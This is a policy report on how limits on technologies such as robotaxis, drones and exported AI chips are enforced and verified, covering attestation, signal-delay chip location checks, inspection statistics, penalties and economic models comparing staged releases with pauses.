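An enforcement point is the place where a limit takes effect. DJI's old geofence took effect on the drone itself, by preventing takeoff. Anthropic's filters run on the operator's servers, and the purchasing agent's 5 p.m. cut-off worked through an access credential that expired. A chip maker could put a limit in the hardware. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a chip that would determine its own location and restrict its operation in places under export controls.

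| Enforcement point | Who can change the limit | Does it work offline? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device | The maker, through updates, and anyone able to alter the device's software | Yes, with the last map it received and its own clock | A log on the device, which the owner may be able to erase |
| Operator's servers | The operator | No, but a system that runs on the servers stops working too | A central log, which the operator holds |
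| Access credential | Whoever issues it | Until it expires | The issuer's records, plus each use if a server checks it |
| Hardware | The chip maker, or whoever holds the key that approves its basic software | Yes | Statements signed by the chip, once it is back online |

A limit enforced on the device works without a network connection, but the person it restrains has physical access to the device and may try to tamper with it. Users can't reach a limit enforced on a server, but an employee with the right access could loosen it for a whole fleet in a minute without anyone outside noticing.

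Credentials are the easiest of the four to put under outside control. A regulator could issue each robotaxi a permission that expires every morning, so the operator could not extend its own hours. This would work only if the car could not drive without a valid permission. Hardware limits are the hardest to tamper with, but also the slowest to correct if they turn out to be wrong.

A restriction can be enforced in more than one place. A robotaxi company might store the permitted area on the car and also have its servers reject trips that end outside it. A mistake in one would then not be enough to cause a breach. That protection disappears if the company updates both from the same faulty map.

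### Clocks and positions

Cruise's first permit required its paid rides to end by 6 a.m., so anyone relying on the car to enforce this limit had to trust its clock. An ordinary quartz clock drifts by only a second or two a day, so tampering is the bigger problem. Someone who can change the setting can make the clock read 11 p.m. at noon. A trusted server can send the time with a digital signature, which lets the device confirm where the message came from. The device can also keep a counter that only goes up, so that it does not accept an old message as new.

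A device that loses contact with its server needs a limit on how long it may keep running. If the limit is 24 hours and a regulator withdraws permission at noon, a device that lost contact just before then could run until almost noon the next day. If the limit is five minutes, a brief network failure would stop devices that still had permission to run. A short limit makes sense where a late stop could kill someone, and a long one where stopping is the greater danger.

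Position data can be missing or false. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that GPS signals are too weak to get through the walls of a data centre and that people can fake them. A car can check its satellite fix against the distance its wheels have turned and its camera images, and treat a disagreement as a warning. The rule also has to cover a system that can't determine its position. The cautious choice is to treat an unknown position as outside the permitted area, which makes it more important that the system can leave safely.

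### Why a safe exit may not be an instant stop

On a freeway, a car that stops the moment its permission ends is more dangerous than one that drives another mile to an exit. A drone that cuts its motors at a boundary falls on whatever is below. An AI agent that stops halfway through moving a customer's records may leave them in neither place.

Sometimes, though, a car should stop at once. After the October 2023 collision in San Francisco, the Cruise car would have done less harm by staying still than by trying to pull over. No single manoeuvre suits every case, so an outside order should state a result and a deadline, such as being off the freeway within ten minutes, and leave the manoeuvre to whatever system or person can see the road.

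If an order makes a fleet of several hundred cars pull over at once, they can block streets that an ambulance needs, so the operator may have to clear some roads first. Stopping chips in a data centre instantly is usually less dangerous. A training run loses the work done since it last saved a copy, which is expensive but harmless. But a chip that runs a hospital's software needs time to hand over to a replacement.

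An outsider can tell a slow exit from a refusal if the operator records when the system received the order to exit, when it acknowledged the order and when it reached a safe state.

### Company records and outside evidence

The easiest check is to ask the operator for its logs. The California DMV now collects operating data from driverless-car companies every month or quarter, and can demand details of a particular incident. It no longer asks companies to report every time a test driver switched off the self-driving mode, because those reports included routine and precautionary interventions and gave little insight into safety. Companies now report only cases in which the test driver had to take over because the system had malfunctioned or could no longer drive reliably. That count should be more useful, although the company's own staff decide which cases to include.

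Austin's school district had evidence independent of Waymo's logs in the dispute over the school run, because its buses carry stop-arm cameras that photograph any vehicle that fails to stop. The cameras also recorded other drivers, which made it fairer to compare Waymo's cars with them. But the cameras could not show that a remote assistant in Michigan had given a Waymo car a wrong answer, as the NTSB later reported. Investigators need the company's records for that. Bus cameras also don't help find cars that drive into closed work zones. Radio receivers near airports are limited in a similar way, since they detect Remote ID signals but miss drones that don't transmit them.

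An operator's count of injuries can miss many cases, as rental scooters in Atlanta show. Between February 2019 and August 2020, Anderson and colleagues identified 296 patients at one hospital whose injuries certainly involved an e-scooter, or 586 including possible cases. Over the same period, riders across the city reported 237 injuries to the rental companies, which passed the reports on to the city. Even if all 237 people had gone to this hospital, the companies would have heard about at most 80% of its certain cases.

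The two counts don't cover exactly the same injuries. Some patients may have been riding their own scooters, and the "possible" group may include people hurt on mopeds or mobility scooters. The companies may also have missed injuries without hiding any, because injured riders have little reason to file a report through an app. Anderson and colleagues want independent monitoring that covers emergency departments and urgent-care clinics, including clinics on college campuses.

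The companies' figures would show the trend in injuries if riders always reported the same share of them. But if injuries fall by 10% while the share reported rises from 40% to 50%, the number of reports rises by 12.5%, and the city concludes that its safety rule has failed. Matching individual patients with the companies' reports would give the reporting rate, which could then be used to correct the figures.

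### How many clean checks are enough?

Suppose an inspector checks a system at *n* random moments and never finds a breach. By the same calculation as for crash-free miles, the highest breach rate *p* that this record leaves plausible, with 95% confidence, is approximately

*p* = 3/*n*.

A run of 100 checks with no violations supports only a claim that the violation rate is below about 3%. A claim that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 needs about 3,000 such checks. An inspector who made five visits a week would need more than 11 years to complete them, so a claim this strong realistically requires automatic checks. Even at a rate just below 1 in 1,000, a fleet that makes 100,000 trips a week could be breaking its limit on nearly 100 of them.

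The checks also have to be good at spotting breaches. If they detect only a share *s* of the breaches present, the bound becomes 3/(*ns*), so an inspector who misses half needs twice as many checks for the same bound. The checks have to be independent too. Taking 3,000 position readings from one car on one night is closer to making one check than 3,000.

Surprise matters even more than the number of checks. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) criticises an American bill on smuggled AI chips for listing "periodic" inspections, because a company that can predict a visit can move the evidence beforehand. In that case *s* is close to zero, and even many clean visits would be weak evidence of compliance.

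Randomly sampling places from a list reveals nothing about places that are not on it. International nuclear inspectors failed to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s, partly because they relied heavily on routine inspections of particular facilities. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) conclude from this in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that inspections have to be part of a wider search for evidence. For example, a regulator might compare a data centre's declared number of chips with its electricity use.

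A few random checks can be enough to detect a large breach. Avellar and Grunewald propose that the US government pick chips by serial number and require their foreign owners to send them to a nearby American embassy or consulate within, say, 24 to 48 hours. If an owner has smuggled a fifth of its chips out of the country, 14 requests have a 96% chance of including at least one smuggled chip. Avellar and Grunewald think the burden would be small because data centres already swap out faulty chips. The embassies would need secure storage and staff who can recognise a replica.

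### Visits, audits and resident evaluators

An inspector who visits a site can see things that nobody chose to log, but companies can stage a visit. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men connected with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, as Avellar and Grunewald describe it, the scheme used non-working replicas with serial-number stickers to stand in for servers that had already gone to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Inspectors can guard against such tricks by verifying the identity of whoever shows them round and by switching on the equipment, which would reveal replicas that don't work.

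Video inspections cost less. An auditor can watch fixed cameras or direct an employee who carries a camera through the building, but AI can now generate a convincing live picture of a data centre that doesn't exist. The auditor can make faking harder by asking for something unpredictable, such as having someone open a particular rack or hold up a code.

Audits of paperwork cover more than visits do. An auditor can follow a sample of chips from the contract to the shipping records and the customer's intake log. Forged papers or a hidden owner can defeat these audits, so Avellar and Grunewald rate their effectiveness as low. They add that the Bureau of Industry and Security, the American agency that enforces export controls, has too few resources to do many of these audits itself. Private auditors could help, but the United States has no system for accrediting them. An auditor whom the company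 chooses and pays would also have a reason to be lenient in order to keep the client.

Resident evaluators work inside a company for months, with access to its staff and systems, and report to somebody outside it. They are most useful for limits on internal use, where the public can't see a breach. Checking Amodei's proposed waiting period, for example, requires access to the company's internal records, because a customer can tell whether a company has released a model but not whether its engineers used that model to help build the next one.

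People who share an office with a company's staff for years may start to see things the company's way. For this reason, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission limits how long the inspectors it posts at nuclear power stations stay at one site. An evaluator also needs the right to report a concern without the company's approval. Otherwise the company gets credit for outside scrutiny while still deciding what outsiders hear.

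### Remote attestation

Remote attestation is hardware-signed proof of what software a machine is running. It works roughly like this:

1. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret key and publishes the means to verify signatures made with it.
2. As the chip starts up, it calculates a fingerprint of its software, a short code that changes if anyone alters the software.
3. The outside checker sends a random number that it has never used before.
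4. The chip signs the number and the fingerprint together and sends them back.
5. The checker verifies the signature and looks for the fingerprint on a list of approved versions.

The new random number prevents a machine from replaying an answer that it recorded last month, before someone changed the software.

A regulator could use attestation to confirm that an AI company's servers run the version with the agreed filters, without reading any customer's messages. However, the company might have other servers that it never declared. Attestation also doesn't show whether the software works, only which software is running. The Waymo cars that drove into a closed freeway lane could have been running the version the company had approved.

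The hardware is not quite ready for the most demanding uses. An attacker who can reinstall an older version of a chip's firmware (its built-in basic software) may bring back a flaw that the manufacturer has fixed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that Nvidia's H100 chips appear to have some protection against this, but that it is probably not secure enough, so new chips might be needed. Even if new chips were introduced, millions of older ones would stay in use for years.

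### Locating a chip by signal delay

Advanced AI chips can already prove their identity with a secret key, and a regulator can combine this with the speed of light to limit where a chip could be. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a message and times the signed reply. If the round trip takes *t* seconds and the signal travels at *v* kilometres per second, the chip's distance *d* from the landmark satisfies

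*d* ≤ *vt*/2.

Light travels about 300,000 km a second in empty space and about 200,000 km a second in glass fibre. A round trip of 10 milliseconds therefore puts the chip within 1,500 km, or within about 1,000 km if the signal went through fibre. A regulator who needs certainty should use 1,500 km, because that figure holds for any connection, while an unusually fast link could make the smaller one wrong.

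Suppose a chip is meant to be in Singapore, and a landmark server there gets its reply in 10 milliseconds. The chip is not in mainland China, because Hainan, the nearest large part of China, is almost 2,000 km away, and even light in empty space would need 13 milliseconds for the round trip. A reply that took 40 milliseconds would not prove that the chip had left Singapore, because a busy network can delay a signal even from the next street.

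Near a border, the method needs much faster replies. Hanoi is about 140 km from China, so the round trip would have to take less than about 0.9 milliseconds, including the chip's response time. Using several landmarks helps because the chip must lie inside all of their circles.

This is much less precise than GPS but harder to fake, as IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* argued when it set out the idea in 2024. It depends on the landmarks being trustworthy and on nobody extracting the chip's key. Avellar and Grunewald also point out that a chip can't reply until somebody has installed and connected it, so smugglers could divert it in transit without any immediate sign.

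A chip that stops reporting may have been stolen or may simply have broken, so its silence needs following up. One study that Avellar and Grunewald cite found that a data centre physically replaced about 0.45% of its AI chips each year because of faults. At that rate, an owner of 10,000 chips would have about 45 break and go silent every year, and a smuggler could report stolen chips as broken. Requiring owners to hand in broken chips would prevent such false reports.

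Even a perfect location check doesn't show what a chip computes or for whom. A company in China can rent a chip in Malaysia over the internet, and the chip would pass every location test. A regulator concerned with how the chip is used has to check the cloud company's customers by comparing what they say they need the chips for with what their business does. Avellar and Grunewald rate that check as low in effectiveness too.

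### Chip tracking in December 2026

Engineers have demonstrated a rudimentary version of the delay check on H100 chips, and Nvidia is developing its own version, reportedly for its newer Blackwell chips first. In December 2025 the company announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips and could indicate which country the chips are in. Nvidia would not say whether the tool could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026).

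Cost does not seem to be the main obstacle. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware work would cost under $1 million. Transformer cites an estimate of 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million per year in total.

People disagree more about whether the system would work at scale. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argued in 2025 that it would not, because chips sit in servers within complicated infrastructure that outsiders can't easily see into. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the proposed requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsored the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia representatives had privately said "yeah, of course we can do this", though he has nothing from them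 in writing. The Center for AI Safety, which supports the bill, complains that the industry opposes deployment and then cites the lack of deployment as a reason for doubt.

*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, takes a middle position. It finds that delay checks combined with physical inspections are the most feasible approach, at a manageable but not trivial cost. It predicts that they will produce leads and make smuggling more expensive, but says their shortcomings have received too little attention. It also recommends that a certified third party run the servers, since a chip maker would otherwise be checking on its own customers.

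The bill, the Chip Security Act, passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously in March 2026. That version would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a security mechanism on exported chips. The department would choose the mechanism. Besides the delay check, the options include inspections and company attestations, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Unlike a hardware attestation, a company's attestation is just its own statement, and no hardware signature protects it. If the department accepted such statements alone, it would be relying on the same kind of evidence as Atlanta did with its scooters.

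*US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reported that the annual defence bill, whose text a senior House Republican released on 8 December 2026, includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips. The bill would also have the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to AI chips, covering a gap left by location checks. Congress was expected to pass the measures within days, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026), but they were not yet law on 9 December.

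### Making a breach unprofitable

Detection deters a company only if something follows from it. By the same reasoning as for drone pilots, a company that thinks only about money will comply when the chance of detection *q* times the penalty *F* exceeds the gain *b*, or

*qF* > *b*.

Suppose a smuggler can make $20 million on a shipment and has a 10% chance of being caught. To deter them, the penalty has to exceed $200 million. If better checks raised the chance to 50%, a penalty above $40 million would be enough. These figures are invented, but a fine equal to the profit is too small whenever some breaches go unnoticed.

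A robotaxi company that exceeds its permitted hours every week, with a 5% chance of detection each time, has a 93% chance of being caught at least once in a year. But if the fine covers only the week that the regulator discovers, the company keeps the profit from the other 51, so the fine still has to be more than 20 times a week's gain to deter it.

A large fine is also useless against someone who can't pay it. Transformer describes shell companies in countries such as Malaysia that import chips legally, relabel them, send them to China and then disappear. A regulator can respond by demanding a deposit before the sale or by holding a more established company responsible. Under American law, Nvidia and the server makers are generally not liable for what a reseller does unless they know that it intends to divert the chips, but they must ask questions when a deal looks suspicious and may not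 deliberately avoid finding out. Making them liable for every diversion would give them a strong reason to check their customers, but they would probably also turn away small, honest buyers who would cost too much to investigate.

For a company with a valuable licence, losing the licence can matter more than any fine. Cruise's driverless service ended because of a suspension. But a regulator may hesitate to impose such a severe penalty for a minor breach, and a company that expects it has more reason to hide mistakes. Lower penalties for companies that report themselves can help. If *R* is the penalty for a breach that the company reports, reporting costs less on average than hiding the breach when *R* < *qF*. With a 20% chance of detection (*q*) and a $10 million penalty (*F*), *R* would have to be below $2 million. *R* should still be more than the company gained from the breach, or breaking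 the rule and reporting it would be profitable.

The formula works less well for accidents. Nobody at Waymo, for example, decided that a car should pass a school bus. A penalty can't make managers fix a fault they don't know about, though it can still lead them to spend more on testing.

### Privacy and trade secrets

Records of a robotaxi's movements can reveal private information about its passengers, such as a trip from home to a clinic. A regulator doesn't need full trip records to check whether cars stayed inside their area. The company could report only the time and place of each boundary crossing and keep the other records itself, while an independent auditor could inspect a random sample in full. For chips, the imprecision of the delay check helps protect privacy, because the check can rule out a country without revealing the exact building. The check also leaves the data on the chip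 private.

Companies can also reasonably want to keep some information secret, such as their customers' names or how a model works. California's DMV proposed that makers of driverless trucks list every route, but dropped the proposal after they objected to the burden. Dropping it spares the makers a lot of paperwork but leaves outsiders with less to compare the trucks' movements against.

An operator can keep its trip logs private and still let the regulator detect tampering. Every night, the operator calculates a fingerprint of the day's log and gives it to the regulator, who can learn nothing about the trips from it. If the regulator later has grounds to demand the log, it can calculate a new fingerprint from the file and check that it matches the old one. A mismatch shows that the log was changed after that night. This cannot prove that the original log was complete, so the regulator would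 still need an independent camera or a hospital's records to find an event that the operator never recorded.

### The power to switch things off

After Chinese authorities raised questions about its chips in 2025, Nvidia said the chips had no "kill switches" or back doors and argued that both were bad ideas. Location checks don't need a kill switch, because a chip can reply to a message without accepting remote commands. Transformer notes that the Chip Security Act doesn't require a shut-off.

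Even so, a channel for outside messages may create a security weakness. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that mandatory location checks could compromise the systems that the chips run. Avellar and Grunewald's design reduces this risk by giving the location software only a limited connection to the rest of the chip. Even with this protection, some foreign customers may buy from Huawei instead if they come to see American chips as spying devices, although Huawei's chips were still well behind at the time of Transformer's article.

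A real shut-off power is more dangerous, because whoever holds it can stop every machine it covers. A thief could use it for extortion, and a government could use it against a foreign hospital or a critical newspaper. One defence is to divide the power among several bodies. Suppose each of three separate bodies has a 1% chance of losing control of its key in a given year. If any one of them could give the order alone, the chance of misuse that year would be about 3%. If two of the three had to agree, it would fall to about 0.03%.

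Dividing the power to issue an emergency order among several bodies need not make it much less reliable in a genuine emergency. If each body is unreachable 5% of the time, a single keyholder would fail to act in one emergency out of 20, while a system that requires any two of three bodies would fail less than 1% of the time. The second figure assumes that the bodies fail independently, which would not be true of three offices in the same ministry.

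The order itself could also be limited to named machines, expire after a day unless the keyholders renew it, and go into a public record. The owner should be able to challenge the order quickly, as companies can when California restricts a driverless-car permit without notice. But a shut-off can only be as precise as the information behind it. When the US government barred foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, the company had no reliable way to check nationality, so Americans lost access as well.

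## What do economic models say about limiting a technology by stages?

Economists have modelled how fast society should expand the use of a technology when nobody yet knows how harmful it is. Their answers depend heavily on where new knowledge comes from. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) distinguishes two sources. Learning by doing means finding out about a technology by building or using more of it, as a city does when it lets robotaxis onto its streets. Learning by waiting means finding out more over time without changing the scale of use, for example when researchers finish a safety study.

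Learning by doing exposes people to harm that may be irreversible, while learning by waiting delays the benefits of a technology that turns out to be safe. Sometimes neither is enough alone. For example, a large, short trial and a small, long one could both miss a side effect that appears only after many people have used a product for years.

### A two-period example

Suppose a technology has a 20% chance of being harmful. Full use is worth 1,000 if it is safe and loses 6,000 if it is harmful. In the first period a regulator can release it fully, run a pilot at 5% of full scale, or pause. After a pilot or a pause, the regulator decides in the second period whether to release it fully. An immediate full release is final, and its average value is

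0.8 × 1,000 − 0.2 × 6,000 = −400.

The pilot costs 5% of that, or 20. If it shows for certain whether the technology is safe, the regulator releases the technology only if it is safe, which is worth 0.8 × 1,000 = 800 on average.

| First period | What the regulator does next | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| Full release | Nothing, because the release is final | −400 |
| Pilot that reveals the truth | Releases only if safe | −20 + 800 = 780 |
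| Pilot that reveals nothing | Does not release | −20 |
| Pilot that reveals nothing | Takes silence for safety and releases | −20 − 400 = −420 |
| Pause that reveals the truth | Releases only if safe | 800 |
| Pause that teaches nothing | Does not release | 0 |

The pilot's small size limits the losses it can cause but doesn't make it informative. The worst result in the table occurs when a regulator runs a careful pilot, hears of no problems and concludes that there are none.

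The 780 also depends on being able to end the pilot. If the first users can't give up a technology that turns out to be harmful, they keep losing in the second period, which lowers the average by another 0.2 × 5% × 6,000 = 60, to 720. The table also leaves out the effect of delay. If waiting a period cut the later benefit by a tenth, a successful pilot and a successful pause would each be worth 80 less.

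### Opening the safest sectors first

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models an economy with many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may cause a disaster. If it does, every sector using the technology suffers damage, and some of those sectors cannot switch back.

In this model, society learns whether a disaster is coming only by waiting. Let *μ* be the estimated probability that one is coming, and *λ* the yearly rate at which it would arrive. As long as no disaster occurs, *μ* falls at the yearly rate *λμ*(1 − *μ*). In the model's numerical example, *μ* starts at 20% and a disaster, if one is coming, takes 20 years to arrive on average. The estimate falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and 3% after 40.

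A sector should adopt the new technology once the extra output outweighs the expected loss from getting stuck with a harmful technology. The sectors with the least potential damage reach that point first, so adoption is gradual, and under reasonable conditions it speeds up as the risk falls. In the model's illustration, full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8%. Adoption should be slower when the technology improves faster because a more capable technology does more damage in a disaster, and because a short delay matters less when the future gains are larger.

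Putting Acemoglu and Lensman's figures into their formula also shows that no sector should switch for roughly the first 18 years in the slower case, or the first nine in the faster one, so the best policy starts as a complete pause on adoption. This is partly because they assume the new technology is no better than the old one at first, so little is lost by waiting. The dates are illustrations rather than forecasts. The researchers set the 20% figure by doubling the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, to allow for lesser disasters.

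Without regulation, firms adopt a new technology too early because they bear only part of the damage it causes. They may also adopt it in the wrong order. Suppose AI-written disinformation on a social network would do great harm to democracy but little to the network's profits, while a warehouse company would pay for most of its AI's mistakes. The network then adopts the technology first, even though its use is more dangerous. A uniform tax delays both companies but doesn't change their order. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that a uniform tax can produce the best outcome only if the sectors that would do the most damage to society are also those whose firms would lose the most.

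A regulator could solve the problem by taxing each sector an amount equal to the expected damage that its firms ignore, but setting these taxes would require very detailed information. A cruder rule is to bar the most dangerous sectors from using the technology until a set date and let the others choose freely. Acemoglu and Lensman show that some rule of this kind always improves on no regulation in their model, and that adding a uniform tax generally improves it further. They do not show that a regulator could find the right date or tell in advance which sectors are most dangerous.

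### A cap for a firm that knows more than its regulator

A developer often knows more about its technology than the regulator does. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) studies a firm that learns by doing and keeps what it learns to itself. The regulator doesn't know what the firm will discover or how quickly, so it looks for the rule with the best result in the worst case.

For a regulator that learns nothing itself, one such rule is a fixed fee *k* with a hard quota *L* on the scale *ℓ* of the technology. The firm's charge is

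*k* if *ℓ* ≤ *L*, and infinite if *ℓ* > *L*.

Once paid, the fee doesn't affect when the firm stops, because it doesn't rise with scale. A firm that gets bad news before reaching the quota will stop on its own, and the more cautious regulator would have wanted it to stop too.

The quota guards against what Koh and Sanguanmoo call weak optimism, when a firm is confident enough to continue but the regulator, with the same evidence, would stop. In the two-period example, suppose a firm would gain 1,000 from a safe technology but could lose at most the 1,500 it owns from a harmful one. It would go ahead at any risk below 40%, whereas society benefits only if the risk is below about 14%. If tests lower the estimated risk from 20% to 15%, the firm would gain 625 on average from going ahead, but society would lose 50.

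The firm can keep receiving good news of this kind, each time just strong enough to persuade it to continue. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that this is the worst case under a wide range of rules, including no regulation and a tax that rises steadily with scale. Each month without a disaster reassures the firm, so it expands further, which makes the eventual disaster larger. With some preferences, society's expected loss has no limit unless something stops the expansion.

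A fixed cap also blocks full release by firms with excellent evidence, even if tests had brought the risk down to 2% and full release would be worth 860 to society. The regulator can't rely on the firm to say how good its evidence is, because a firm that is only weakly optimistic has an incentive to exaggerate.

### A cap that moves

A regulator that learns for itself can adjust the cap. In the 2026 paper, Koh and Sanguanmoo add learning by waiting and let the regulator see part of what the firm sees. The scale at date *t*, *ℓ*ₜ, can grow but never shrink. The regulator sets caps *c*₁ ≤ *c*₂ ≤ *c*₃ ≤ …, and the firm pays nothing while *ℓ*ₜ ≤ *c*ₜ but faces a prohibitive penalty above that. The cap acts as a speed limit because the firm starts date *t* at scale *ℓ*ₜ₋₁ and can grow by at most *c*ₜ − *ℓ*ₜ₋₁.

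Each cap is the scale that the regulator would choose if it controlled the technology directly and had only its own information. The caps maximise

E[Σ *β*^(*t*−1) *V*(*π*ₜ, *c*ₜ)],

where *π*ₜ is the estimated probability at date *t* that the technology is beneficial, *V* is the resulting expected benefit to society at scale *c*ₜ, and *β*, between 0 and 1, gives later periods less weight. The limit is adaptive because *c*ₜ depends on what the regulator has learned by then. In the two-period example, *c*₁ might be 5%, with *c*₂ rising to 100% if the pilot shows that the technology is safe and staying at 5% if it doesn't.

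To state the two theorems, let *W*(*R*, *F*, *U*) be society's expected benefit under a rule *R* when the firm learns in the way *F* and has the preferences *U*. Let *G*(*R*) be the worst value of *W* over every *F* and *U* that the model allows. If *S* is the adaptive speed limit, Theorem 1 is that

*G*(*S*) ≥ *G*(*R*) for every rule *R*.

No other tax, subsidy or cap gives society a better guarantee than the speed limit. The proof compares the speed limit with direct control. If the firm knows nothing that the regulator doesn't, no rule can do better than letting the regulator choose the scale. If the firm knows more, it may stay below the cap, but only when its information makes holding back attractive even to a firm with a large appetite for risk, in which case holding back is also good for society.

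Theorem 2 applies when the technology has a finite number of possible scales. If *G*(*R*) = *G*(*S*) and *R* is time-consistent, then *R* = *S*. Under a time-consistent rule, the regulator never has a clearly better rule to switch to, whatever has happened so far. Time consistency matters because a firm that expects a regulator to give way can change its behaviour now to influence the later rule. A pause that ends on a fixed date regardless of what people learn would generally not be time-consistent, since a regulator who received bad news would want to extend it.

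The theorems concern the worst case, so a regulator who knew something about how firms learn might do better on average with another rule. They also cover only a firm that wants roughly what society wants but ignores some of the harm or takes an outsized share of the gains. The model does not cover users who intend to cause harm.

### Learning through use, and paying for harm

Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, puts more weight on learning by doing. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) assumes that the chance of discovering a harm equals the technology's current use as a share of full use. A pilot at 5% of full use would therefore have only a 5% chance of exposing a harmful technology. In the paper's two-period example, a pilot that found no harm would lower the estimated risk from 20% to 19.2%, and full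 release would still lose 343 on average. The pilot would have to cover a third of full use before finding no harm could justify expanding it.

Under Gans' assumption, a partial release can be worse than either full release or none if people can abandon the technology, its benefits and harms arise afresh in each period, and nobody can learn by waiting. Immediate full release loses 400 on average in the first period but is certain to reveal the truth, which is worth 800 in the second, for a total of 400. A half-scale release is worth nothing, and one at a third of full scale loses 133.

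The answer changes again if users can't give the technology up. At a 20% risk, it is best never to release it. At 15%, the best first step is to release it at almost half of full scale, because the value of what the regulator would learn narrowly outweighs the harm that might become permanent. A regulator is unlikely to know the risk precisely enough to tell these two cases apart.

Gans concludes that a pause is "not necessarily a cautious approach to learning about AI harms". Laboratory tests work well for drugs and building materials, but they may miss harms that depend on how people respond. A social media algorithm might look harmless in a short test and still change how millions of people behave. Gans's argument is a good one against a pause during which nobody could discover the harm. It is much weaker for dangers that researchers can study in a laboratory, and weaker still if the first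 full-scale failure could be irreversible.

*Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) models ways to regulate two competing technologies after the first signs of harm. Liability, which makes firms pay for harm after it occurs, does at least as well as taxing a technology known to be harmful. The tax does at least as well as banning the technology's use, and banning research does worst. Liability can do better than the tax because firms also take suspected harm into account, whereas the regulator can tax only known harm. Bans do poorly because further research may improve a harmful technology until its benefits exceed its costs.

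That ranking depends on the harm being moderate enough for two rounds of improvement to outweigh it. The harmful technology in the two-period example destroys 7,000 of value to produce 1,000 of benefit, which is well above that level of harm. Gans accepts that the case for prohibition is stronger when the harm is very large.

Like a fine, liability doesn't deter a firm that can't pay. If the firm in the example had to cover the full 6,000, it would expect to lose 400 and would hold back without any cap. If it has only 1,500 to lose, it goes ahead. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) make this objection and point to the financial industry, where limited liability encouraged excessive risks before the 2008 crisis. Liability and a cap can work together, because liability reduces the harm that a firm ignores and a cap limits the damage from the rest.

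### What the models leave out

Scale is a single number in both of Koh and Sanguanmoo's models. It could stand for the computing power used in training or for how widely people use a product. But 100 robotaxis in quiet suburbs at night and 100 in a city centre at rush hour would have the same scale, although they endanger different people and a regulator would learn different things from them. None of these models includes place or hour, so a regulator can't use them to judge whether a night-only permit is better than a smaller fleet running all day. Acemoglu and Lensman's sectors come closest to a limit by context.

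The speed limit also requires a regulator who can measure the scale and impose a penalty that no firm would risk. Real penalties are finite, and inspectors miss breaches. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026; a different economist from Gans) models six rules for AI companies and sets out what a regulator would have to observe under them. To make researchers use an older model, for example, the regulator must know which model they are using. To cap the monthly risk of catastrophe, it must know the risk itself, as judged by outside assessors. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open who should set their limit and how anyone would monitor it.

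Koh and Sanguanmoo's 2024 model also has no competition between firms, as *Racing to Ruin* (2026) points out. That paper studies rival developers whose progress creates a shared risk of disaster. If several companies add to the same danger, a cap on one may leave the others free to reach the dangerous scale first.

Gan separates the danger of each month that a powerful model is in use from the danger of each step to a more powerful one. A pause on development removes the danger of new steps while it lasts, but waiting can still be dangerous because existing models remain in use. Slower development spreads the same steps over more months, so it helps only if people use the time to make the technology safer.

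### When the best cap is zero

Koh and Sanguanmoo's theorems give no general reason to prefer a small release to a pause. A pause is a cap of zero, which the theorems allow for as long as the evidence supports it. In the two-period example, the best first cap is zero if waiting would reveal the truth, and 5% if only a 5% pilot would reveal it. If the regulator could never learn anything, the cap would stay at zero permanently, because full release loses 400 on average.

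Gan's model includes a policy that begins with a pause on improving AI. The company first puts all its computing power into safety research, then follows its original development path some months late. In one version, this leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of service. Gan based the scenario on the AI Futures Project's judgements rather than on measurements, and the result depends on how productive safety research is. The danger from the most advanced AI system would start at about 57 times the proposed monthly limit, so researchers would have to halve it nearly six times. At the assumed pace, that would take at least 17 of the 30 months available. If the research were less than 57% as productive as assumed, no policy could meet both the risk limit and the deadline.

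The choice between a pilot and a pause in the two-period example comes down to two probabilities. Let *p* be the chance that the pilot reveals the truth and *w* the chance that the pause does. If the regulator releases the technology only after learning that it is safe, the pilot is worth 800*p* − 20 and the pause 800*w*. The pilot is better when

*p* − *w* > 0.025.

It therefore must raise the chance of learning the truth by more than 2.5 percentage points. A small pilot could easily do that for a common fault, but perhaps not for a rare one or for a danger that appears only at full scale.

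## When does a scoped restriction work better than a blanket pause?

A scoped restriction has the advantage when most of the harm occurs in a small part of a system's use and someone can tell when the system enters that part. A blanket pause has the advantage when nobody knows where the harm will occur, or when the danger arises before the public gets the system at all. Six questions help to tell these situations apart:

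1. Does the harm fall inside an identifiable boundary, such as certain hours, places or users?
2. Can anyone observe that boundary? A clock shows when an exam starts, but no instrument shows why someone wants a piece of code.
3. Can people reverse the harm? If they can, a badly drawn limit is a mistake they can correct.
4. Does limited use reveal the danger, or would a small trial look safe either way?
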